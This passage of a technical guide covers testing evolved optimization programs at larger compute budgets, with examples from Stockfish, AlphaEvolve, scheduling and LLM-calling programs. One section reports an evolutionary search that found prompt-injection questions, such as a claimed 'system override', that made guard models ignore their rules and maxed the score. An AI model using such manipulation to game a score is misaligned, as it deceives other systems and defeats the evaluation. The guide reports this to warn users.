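The study also shows why the test needs a baseline. In one series of experiments with CPLEX and a tuner called SMAC, all three selection methods had a median speedup of 0.79 with 40 days of processor time, where a value below 1 means slower than the default settings. Even a hypothetical method that always picked the best available settings reached only 0.95. Every candidate may be worse than the default in such a case, and comparing the candidates only with one another would not reveal this.

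### Stockfish's staged tests

Stockfish's programmers face the same choice many times a year and follow a fixed procedure. According to the Stockfish guidelines, a change must first pass a test in short games, with 10 seconds per player plus 0.1 seconds per move, and then a second test with 60 seconds plus 0.6. Contributors who expect a change to work better in very long games may also be able to test it with 180 seconds plus 1.8 per move, or with 60 seconds and eight processor threads.

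The short test saves computation by rejecting most bad changes early. In the guidelines' example, a simplification passed after 38,008 short games and 91,232 long ones. Each long game allows six times as much time, so the second stage took roughly 14 times as much computation as the first.

Each stage uses a sequential test, which stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential probability ratio test* defines the basic version. It compares two hypotheses by the ratio of the probabilities that they give to the results so far:

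λₙ = [*f*₁(*X*₁)/*f*₀(*X*₁)] × … × [*f*₁(*X*ₙ)/*f*₀(*X*ₙ)].

Here *f*₀ and *f*₁ are the probabilities of a result *X* under the two hypotheses. Stockfish's test ends when the logarithm of the ratio reaches 2.94 or −2.94. Since 2.94 is the natural logarithm of 0.95/0.05, the chance of a wrong decision is about 5% when one of the hypotheses is exactly true.

Chessprogramming Wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test* lists the hypotheses that Stockfish compares. They are gains of 0 and 2 Elo in short games, and 0.5 and 2.5 Elo in long games. For simplifications, they are −1.75 and 0.25 Elo, so simpler code doesn't have to make the program stronger. Stockfish's *Statistical Methods and Algorithms in Fishtest* adds that these values are in "normalized Elo", a unit that makes the expected length of a test independent of how many games end in draws. Fishtest also counts games in pairs, with five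 possible outcomes from two losses to two wins, so tests need many fewer games.

Users of evolved programs can adapt this test to compare a 3,000-second run with 30 short runs, one instance at a time. Suppose the two hypotheses are that the long run wins on 50% of instances and that it wins on 60%. Each win for the long run then adds ln(0.6/0.5) = 0.18 to the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, and each loss subtracts ln(0.5/0.4) = 0.22. If the true share is 60%, the test takes about 130 instances on average, while a test of fixed size with the same error rates needs about 265. If the true share is 80%, the adapted test takes only about 30 on average.

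Stopping early leaves less evidence about rare failures. After 30 long runs without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is still 9.5%. A user who wants both the comparison and a tighter bound can use the sequential test for the comparison, then continue with the long run alone until it has completed 200 instances.

Results from short games have misled Stockfish's programmers from early on. In *Stockfish scaling*, Schröder asked on a chess programming forum whether tests at 15 and 60 seconds agreed. One of the developers replied that changes that succeeded at 15 seconds had often failed at 60. The longer test also had stricter conditions, so the extra time may not have caused some of these failures.

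Some parts of Stockfish now have their own testing rule. Viren6 (2024), in *Dev Builds » 20240523-1929*, added warnings to the source code to keep contributors from repeating a change that had to be reversed. The accompanying tests of rules that reduce search depth measured a gain of 4.28 Elo over 200,000 short games and a loss of 1.48 Elo over 100,000 very long ones. FauziAkram (2025), in *Dev Builds » 20250125-1929*, later gathered these warnings in one place and marked the affected values with asterisks. According to the source code comment, anyone who changes a marked value or adds a similar condition must test with at least 180 seconds per player plus 1.8 seconds per move.

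Contributors have since tuned the program for long games even when this makes it weaker in short ones. FauziAkram (2026), in *Dev Builds » 20260218-0454*, reports new settings that passed two tests in very long games and then lost a short test that checked for the expected loss. FauziAkram (2026), in *Dev Builds » 20260510-0949*, describes a similar change three months later. Calculated from the game counts, the differences in Elo were:

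| Change | First test, very long games | Second test, very long games | Short games |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | +4.1 | +3.0 | −5.6 |
| May 2026 | +1.4 | +2.4 | −1.5 |

The user of an evolved program can keep a similar list by marking in the code any cooling rate, pruning threshold or restart count that depends on the running time, and can repeat the long test whenever someone edits one of them. But the user shouldn't copy the rule that a program must pass a short test first. Under that rule, Stockfish would have rejected the settings that Next Chess Move reports from February 2022, which failed in short games but won in very long ones.

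### Scoring the whole performance profile

All the tests so far happen after evolution has finished. A developer planning a new experiment can instead have the evaluator score each program at many points in its run, which gives programs that improve late a better chance of surviving.

In *Automatically improving the anytime behaviour of optimisation algorithms*, López-Ibáñez and Stützle (2014) tuned algorithms for their performance over a whole run. They plotted the objective value of the best solution found so far against running time, where lower is better for both. They then measured the area between this curve and a reference point with a long running time and a high objective value. This area, called the hypervolume, summarizes the whole curve in one number that an ordinary tuner can maximize.

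López-Ibáñez and Stützle used SCIP, an open-source solver with more than 200 settings, as one of their test programs. Tuning raised its average hypervolume from 0.985 to 0.994. The tuned settings ranked well ahead of the default by solution quality after 10 seconds. They found no significant difference between the two after 300 seconds, so the early improvement did not clearly make the final solutions worse.

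The gain was larger for an ant system, a method that builds many tours and favours links that appeared in earlier good ones. Its hypervolume rose from 0.908 with the default settings to between 0.958 and 0.963 with tuned ones. Some of the improvement can come from changing settings during the run, which can suit both early and late stages better than keeping them fixed. Varying only the number of ants raised the hypervolume from 0.908 to 0.918 when people chose the schedule, and to 0.935 when a tuner did.

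The choice of tuner also affected the result. Tuning SCIP for hypervolume with irace gave 0.993, but tuning it with ParamILS gave 0.987, barely above the default of 0.986. Radulescu, López-Ibáñez and Stützle (2013) applied the same kind of score to evolutionary algorithms that optimize several objectives at once.

A single number for the whole curve can still select for fast starts. Among the tuned versions of the ant system, the one with the highest hypervolume improved fastest but reached a worse final result. López-Ibáñez and Stützle attribute this to their reference point, which gave more weight to speed. The delivery programs A and B from the earlier example show how much such choices matter. The values are the excess lengths of their routes, so lower is better:

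| What the evaluator scores | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Result at 100 s | 10.0% | 21.0% |
| Average from 100 to 1,000 s, logarithmic time | 7.0% | 8.8% |
| Average from 100 to 1,000 s, ordinary time | 6.3% | 6.1% |
| Result at 1,000 s | 5.5% | 3.0% |
| Average from 100 to 10,000 s, logarithmic time | 6.1% | 5.3% |

On a logarithmic scale, the time from 100 to 200 seconds counts as much as the time from 500 to 1,000. A's fast start then outweighs its worse result at the end, and the evaluator keeps A even though every run lasts 1,000 seconds. A developer who knows the deployment budget can score the result at that budget. An average over the curve makes sense when users will stop the program at different times, and it should give the most weight to the times when they are likely to stop it.

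LLM-designed optimizers can be scored the same way. LLaMEA, for example, uses the area over the convergence curve, which is larger when an optimizer finds good solutions early within a fixed number of function evaluations.

Longer evaluations also reduce the number of programs the loop can try, to a tenth as many with the same computation if every run lasts 1,000 seconds instead of 100. Scoring all programs at 100 seconds and the best 5% again at 1,000 takes only 50% more computation than the 100-second runs alone. This can find a better program among those with good early results, but it would still miss B if B's score at 100 seconds is not in the top 5%. Running a few randomly chosen programs for 1,000 seconds too would keep some chance of finding B.

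For contract algorithms, the evaluator has to combine results from separate runs with different time limits, such as 100, 300 and 1,000 seconds. Scoring by the mean favours programs that do well on average, while scoring by the worst result relative to a baseline favours programs that are acceptable at every limit. Varying the limit also tests whether a program adapts its schedule to the time available.

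### When the full budget costs too much to test

If a deployment run takes a month on a cluster, nobody will make 200 test runs at that budget, so the user has to decide how far results from smaller budgets still apply at the larger one.

A curve fitted to measurements from shorter runs can badly mispredict the result of a longer one. Suppose a program's routes are 10% too long after 100 seconds and 5.5% too long after 1,000. One curve through these points levels off at 5% and predicts 5.05% after 10,000 seconds. The other falls by the same factor with every tenfold increase in time and predicts 3.0%. At 300 seconds the two curves differ by less than a percentage point (6.7% against 7.5%), so a third measurement there may not show which is right if the results are noisy.

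The user can test a prediction before relying on it. If a curve fitted to results up to 1,000 seconds correctly predicts a new result at 3,000 seconds, its prediction for 10,000 seconds is more credible. If it fails at 3,000, there is no reason to trust it at 10,000. Programs with similar early curves can level off at different times, so each program needs its own check.

The experiments of Styles and colleagues suggest roughly how close the test budget should be to the deployment budget. LKH's default settings solved 99% of the hard instances within 2,900 seconds. Selecting settings on intermediate instances, which took at least an eighth of that time, worked well. Selecting on easy instances, which took less than a fiftieth, gave settings worse than the default. For Fuego, selecting with a third of the final number of playouts worked better than selecting with a thirtieth. These ratios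 come from a few programs and don't set a safe limit, but they suggest that testing within a factor of three to eight of the deployment budget is better than running much shorter tests.

How the program responds to a larger budget matters more than how many times larger the budget is. For an interruptible search with an exact score, a wrong prediction mainly wastes computation. With an inexact score, the curve may rise smoothly until the search reaches a flaw in the score, then fall in a way the earlier points don't predict. A contract algorithm's results can also change abruptly, for example when its table no longer fits in memory. For these programs, a smooth curve is not enough to justify a much larger budget.

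A few runs at the full budget are therefore more useful than a more elaborate fit. Five runs without a failure leave an upper bound of 45% on the failure rate, so they give almost no protection against rare faults. But they execute the late branches, fill the tables and show how much memory the program needs. If even one such test run would take too much compute, the user can split the large budget into independent runs, each at the largest budget that has passed the test. The user then has to check the chosen result with the independent measure.

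## Choosing between a cap, a new test and a check on every output

A user with more compute than the evaluator had can cap the program at its tested budget, test it at a larger budget and raise the cap, or allow any budget and check every result independently. The choice depends mostly on what happens to a result after the search and on whether the program affects anything before the search ends.

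### When each policy is enough

Keeping the tested budget needs no further runs. It makes sense when the results are already good enough or when a bad result would do irreparable damage.

A new test pays off when the program will run many times. In the delivery example, longer runs save nearly 100 kilometres per day, or about 50 dollars at 50 cents per kilometre. The full test takes 800 processor-hours, which cost 40 dollars at 5 cents each, so the savings cover the cost of the test within a day.

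Doing 200 test runs to approve one run makes little sense for a single problem. The user can spend those 800 hours on the search and then check the result. Georgiev and colleagues use evolved heuristics this way, since they can run "cheaply and at scale". A cap of 100 seconds gives up much of that advantage.

Checking an answer can take much less computation than finding it. One problem given to AlphaEvolve was to choose as many points as possible on a 64 × 64 grid so that no three form an isosceles triangle. Earlier researchers had found 110 points and suspected that 112 were possible, but many months of attempts failed. AlphaEvolve found 112 after a few days. A computer can check this result in about a second by going through all 227,920 triples of points and comparing squared distances, which are whole numbers. The result of the check doesn't depend on how long the search ran.

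Few checks are this reliable. Suppose a share *f* of all runs give faulty results and a share *q* of the faulty results pass the check, while all sound results pass. The faulty share of the accepted results is then

*fq* / (*fq* + 1 − *f*).

If the check misses 1% of faulty results, this gives:

| Faulty results before the check | Faulty results among those accepted |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01% |
| 50% | 1% |
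| 99% | 50% |
| 99.9% | 91% |

A check that works well for short runs can fail for long ones if long runs nearly always reach a flaw in the score. A user who repeats such a run until a result passes the check will probably accept a faulty one. A high rejection rate is a reason to stop and repair the score.

A check on validity also accepts poor results. A problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad asks for the fewest rectangular tiles that can cover an *n* × *n* grid while leaving one square uncovered in each row and column. Georgiev and colleagues scored programs only on grids where *n* is a perfect square. One program found the optimum for all of these, such as 45 tiles for *n* = 36, but only for some other values of *n*. A tiling with too many tiles is still valid, so the user needs a baseline tile count to detect the excess.

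### Four questions about the program

The choice depends first on whether the score is exact. If it is, extending an interruptible search risks little more than wasted time. If it isn't, the user needs a test at the larger budget or a separate check on each result.

A separate check helps only if there is time for it before anyone uses the result. If there isn't, it matters whether errors can be undone. A bad delivery route wastes a day's fuel, and the company can go back to the old program the next morning, but a wrong dose of medicine may do permanent harm.

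If the program acts while it runs, for example by moving a machine or sending messages, a check on the final output comes too late to prevent those actions.

| Case | Exact score | Check before use | Errors can be undone | Acts while running | Suitable policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical construction | yes | complete | yes | no | any budget, with an exact check |
| Data-centre scheduling rule | no | validity only | mostly | yes | new test when jobs or machines change |
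| Component designed in a simulator | no | finer simulation and prototype | not after production | no | any budget, with a check on every design |
| Controller with a deadline | usually no | quick checks only | often not | yes | tested budget, with a new test before any increase |
| Program that calls a language model | depends on the task | depends on the task | depends on its tools | if it has tools | tested calls and model version |

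### A mathematical construction

The evolved optimizer for matrix multiplication works with floating-point numbers, so a procedure could look correct when it is only approximately correct. To prevent this, Novikov and colleagues' evaluator rounds every number in the procedure to the nearest integer or half-integer before testing it. For 4 × 4 matrices, the procedure must then reproduce a table of 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 numbers exactly. Each number is a sum of 48 terms with two multiplications per term, so the check takes about 393,000 multiplications, a fraction of a second on an ordinary computer. The optimizer can run for any length of time under this check. It still needs a memory limit and a way to save its best result, to protect the machine and the user's time.

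Checking becomes much harder when a claim covers infinitely many cases. Georgiev and colleagues looked for small Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction, in finite geometries with a prime number of points on each line. They scored each program on many large primes, but these tests can't prove that a construction works for all primes. In three dimensions, Google's reasoning system Deep Think wrote proofs, and AlphaProof could turn a simple enough proof into one that a computer can verify. In four dimensions, the proofs were too difficult for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked them by hand. If every result needs days of expert work, a user can verify only a few, even if the search takes little compute.

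### Google's scheduling rule

Borg, Google's cluster management system, assigns computing jobs to machines. Novikov and colleagues evolved the function that ranks the machines for each job. Let *c* be the processor capacity the job needs divided by what the machine has free, and *m* the same ratio for memory. The score is

−(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*),

and a higher score is better. For a job that needs 2 processors and 8 gigabytes of memory:

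| Free processors | Free memory | *c* | *m* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.0 |
| 4 | 64 GB | 0.5 | 0.125 | −4.9 |
| 20 | 80 GB | 0.1 | 0.1 | −2.2 |

The rule favours machines whose free resources have the same proportions as the job's needs. Filling the second machine's processors would leave a lot of memory that no job could use. Between machines with equal proportions, it favours the emptier one.

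The function that ranks machines for Borg does a few divisions per machine and stops, so a larger compute budget changes nothing. It can't choose a machine that is unable to run the job, because Borg rules out unsuitable machines first. A poor ranking wastes capacity, but operators can restore the earlier rule.

The remaining risk is in the inputs. Novikov and colleagues scored the rule in a simulator with past workloads, tested it on recent workloads that evolution had not used, and measured its effect after deployment. It recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources, and they reported that by May 2025 it had been in production for over a year. They chose it over a method based on deep reinforcement learning partly because people can read the code and predict what it does.

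A similar rule needs a new test when the mix of jobs or machines changes. Unusual inputs are also worth testing separately. For example, a job that requested no processor capacity would make this function divide by zero unless other code prevents it. If someone used the same formula to score a search over assignments of 1,000 jobs at once, the program would contain a search with an inexact score, and its compute budget would matter again.

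### A component designed in a simulator

Novikov and colleagues reported in May 2026 that Google regularly uses AlphaEvolve to help design its AI chips. One early proposal removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit. Before accepting it, Google required verification that the circuit still worked, and the chip's designers confirmed the change. An error in the circuit found after production would have been much harder to correct than a bad scheduling rule.

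There is no such test of correctness for a heat sink, a metal part that cools a processor. Suppose an evolved program searches for good shapes using a simulator that divides the part into 1-millimetre cubes, and each simulation takes a second. Using 0.1-millimetre cubes would be more accurate, but it would require 1,000 times as many cubes, so each simulation would take at least 17 minutes. That is too slow for searching through thousands of shapes but fast enough for checking one.

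The user can therefore let the search run for a day, test the best shape in the finer simulation and then build a prototype. If the two simulations share a wrong assumption about airflow, only the prototype will reveal it. Comparing it with a second prototype, built from a 100-second run, shows whether the extra search improved the real part. Two prototypes are cheap compared with a production run of 50,000 parts, but the 200 needed for a full test of the program probably would not be.

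Novikov and colleagues divided the checking in a similar way when they optimized code for FlashAttention, a method that speeds up a central calculation in language models. They compared each new version with the original on random inputs. Human experts then confirmed that the final version, which ran 32% faster, was correct for all possible inputs. The thorough check was practical because only one version needed it.

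### A controller with a deadline

Suppose a vehicle plans its steering and speed ten times per second. Each plan has 100 milliseconds, with 80 for the search, 10 for checking that the path avoids known obstacles, and 10 in reserve for switching to a simple braking manoeuvre. A check that takes longer than 10 milliseconds doesn't fit into this schedule, and each plan affects the vehicle before the next search begins.

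Even rare failures matter because the controller makes 864,000 plans in 24 hours of driving. After 200 test runs without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1.5%, or about 13,000 failures in that time. Lowering the bound to one failure per 24 hours of driving requires about 2.6 million test plans without a failure. At 80 milliseconds each, these take only 58 hours of search.

The calculation assumes that plans are independent, but plans made a tenth of a second apart solve nearly the same problem. The test should therefore cover many separate journeys. The program also has to drive a simulated or real vehicle, so that each plan affects the next situation. Recorded situations aren't enough, because with a longer search the program may steer the vehicle into situations missing from the recordings.

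Extra search time can also make control worse, even if every plan is better. A vehicle travelling at 20 metres per second moves one metre in 50 milliseconds, so if the search takes 50 milliseconds longer, the vehicle will be one metre further from where it was measured when the plan is ready. A faster computer avoids this delay, but it also lets the program examine more candidates before the same deadline. If the number of candidates is capped, the search finishes early, and the controller can hold the plan until the usual moment so that the timing matches the test.

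For such a controller, the tested budget is the sensible default. A slower planning problem allows better checks. Power grid operators, for example, need generator settings that meet demand at low cost without overloading any line. Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve helped raise the share of feasible solutions a neural network found for this problem from 14% to over 88%, so up to 12% could still be infeasible. If there is time, a program can test each solution against the grid's equations and send the failures to a conventional solver.

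### Programs that call a language model

An evolved program can call an LLM. More calls may then produce new kinds of behaviour as well as more search, because each reply can change the program's next prompt.

Georgiev and colleagues tried this with a logic puzzle. Three guards stand in front of three doors hiding 0, 100 and 110 dollars. One guard always tells the truth, one always lies, and one is truthful only about the first door. The evolved program asks two yes/no questions and then opens a door. Cheap LLMs played the guards, and the score was the average prize over all 36 arrangements of guards and prizes. Opening a random door would average 70 dollars.

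AlphaEvolve soon found questions that should always win 110 dollars. But the cheap models often answered them wrongly, so evolution continued with other wordings:

| Kind of question | Average prize |
|---|---|
| Logically correct question | $83 |
| Same question with clearer instructions | $94 |
| Request to answer as the truthful guard | $98 |
| Claim that a system error requires truthful answers | $103 |
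| Claim that a "system override" is in effect | $110 |

One proposal from the evolutionary loop described the change of approach as "a form of prompt injection", text that makes a model ignore its instructions. The winning program got the maximum score by breaking the puzzle's rules.

These programs made only two calls per puzzle, and the manipulative questions emerged over many generations, so the experiment doesn't show that a finished program changes its behaviour when it gets more calls. But a program could also search for wordings during a single run. Suppose it rephrases a question until it gets a usable answer, and one wording in 100 makes the model ignore its instructions. The chance of hitting such a wording is about 10% with a limit of 10 calls and over 99% with a limit of 500.

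Calls can also bring in new code. In the guessing game described earlier, programs could call a second LLM to write a search function and then run that function. A user can't tell what the function will do by reading the evolved program, and testing the program once doesn't cover functions written later. A user should run such code with its own time and memory limits and without network access.

More calls don't necessarily give better answers. *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) evolved programs that solve problems from AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, using at most ten LLM calls per problem. The best program used seven calls, three to produce solutions, three to review them and one to combine the results. It would still make seven calls if the limit were 100.

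*MLExpert* (2026) used the same ten-call limit and had several LLMs write such programs. The researchers developed the programs on the 2025 problems, froze them and tested them on three other years:

| Program written by | Calls per problem | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| MLExpert-SFT | 3.51 | 38.1% |
| Kimi-K3 | 8.65 | 40.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 9.39 | 48.1% |
| People (majority vote of five answers) | 5 | 24.8% |

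Each percentage comes from 270 answers (30 problems per year, with three runs each) and has a standard error of up to about 3 points. The difference between the first two programs could therefore be due to chance, although one makes more than twice as many calls. Their lead over the majority vote is larger than chance would easily explain.

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) got the opposite result in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*. All the evolved programs in their AIME comparison did worse than a majority vote on the test problems. The usual selection method runs each program three times on 30 problems, which leaves a standard error of up to 5 points, so it favours lucky programs. The selected programs' accuracy on the same problems fell when Gideoni and colleagues ran them ten times. A new test of an evolved program therefore needs many repetitions. It also needs a majority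 vote as a baseline, because the two studies disagree about which is better.

Switching to a new model version is a separate change from raising the call limit. Lange and colleagues found that their program also improved results with three other OpenAI models. In *Overcoming the Weakest-Link Effect in LLM-Driven Program Optimization via Heterogeneous Edit Recombination* (2026), a program evolved with a 0.6-billion-parameter model still did best with a 7-billion-parameter model. Both programs organize the steps of solving a problem, and most models can follow those steps. A program that depends on a particular weakness, like the "system override" question, would probably lose its advantage with a model that resists such tricks.

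If the program only returns an answer and someone can check it, extra calls mainly cost money. If the program can run code, send messages or change files, the user should keep the tested number of calls, model version and tools until a new test covers the change.

### Changes that should reopen the decision

A decision about the budget applies only to the conditions under which someone made it. The following changes are reasons to look at it again, even if nobody has edited the program:

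| Change | What may be different | First step |
|---|---|---|
| Faster machine | more search within the same time limit | compare candidates per run with the tested number |
| More cores | a larger search in a different order | restore the tested number of processes |
| Longer limit | late branches and slower schedules | test at the new limit |
| More frequent calls | more chances for a rare failure | recalculate the expected number of failures |
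| Chained calls | several runs become one search | add up their budgets |
| New solver or model version | different results from the same call | repeat the test at the current budget |
| Larger inputs | more memory, fewer passes through the problem | compare their size with the test instances |

Some of these cases need only a short check. If the cap counts candidates and the program never reads the clock, a faster machine only makes the program finish sooner. Calling the program more often leaves each run unchanged but produces more failures. A failure rate of 0.1% means one failure every 100 days at 10 runs per day, but 10 failures per day at 10,000 runs per day.

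Gurobi gives its customers similar advice about tuned solver settings. It recommends retuning them, or at least comparing them with the defaults, after a change to the problem's formulation, a significant change in the size or value range of the data, or any minor or major solver update. The advice doesn't mention longer time limits or faster machines. Stockfish's rule for its marked search values complements this advice by covering edits to the program.

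### The record and the log

A short record makes such changes visible. For a hypothetical route-planning program, it could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Program | version 14, with a fingerprint of the file |
| Outside software | solver version 12.0; no LLM calls |
| Tested budgets | 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 million candidates |
| Hardware | one core, about 10,000 candidates per second, 4 GB of memory |
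| Instances | 200 new problems with 50 to 200 stops, one seed each |
| Results | routes 9.8% too long at 1 million candidates, 5.4% at 30 million; no invalid routes |
| Enforced cap | 30 million candidates, one process, 4 GB, 2 hours |
| Accepted inputs | up to 200 stops; otherwise use the nearest-stop tour |

The largest tested budget is above the cap, as in the test described earlier. For a program that calls an LLM, the record should include the call limit, the tools and the exact model version. *MLExpert*, for instance, names its model as gpt-4.1-nano-2025-04-14. A general name such as "the latest model" can refer to different software from month to month.

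Once the program is in use, each run should log the program version, input size, number of candidates examined, elapsed and processor time, peak memory, score, result of any independent check and reason for stopping. The time of the last improvement is also useful. If the program calls an LLM, the log should include the prompts and replies, because a count of calls wouldn't show whether the program had switched from honest questions to manipulative ones.

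| Sign in the log | Possible cause |
|---|---|
| Candidates per second rise | new hardware or a change in the scoring code |
| More runs reach the wall-clock limit | a busy machine, larger inputs or hanging calls |
| Score rises but the independent measure falls | the search exploits an error in the score |
| Last improvement comes later in each run | harder inputs, for which the budget may be too small |
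| More LLM calls per problem | replies from a new model version trigger retries |

The user can set alarm levels from the test results. If 2% of test runs used the fallback, a batch of 500 runs should contain about 10 that do. Only about 0.3% of batches would contain 20 or more by chance, so 20 is a reasonable level at which to investigate.

If an independent check takes too long to run on every result, checking a random sample can reveal drift, but slowly. With a check on 5% of results and a failure rate of 1%, the first detected failure comes after 2,000 runs on average, and about 19 others have gone unnoticed by then. Checking every result for the first few hundred runs after a change shortens this delay. If an alarm goes off, the user can return to the last recorded program version and budget that passed under the current conditions, or switch to the fallback while looking for the cause.
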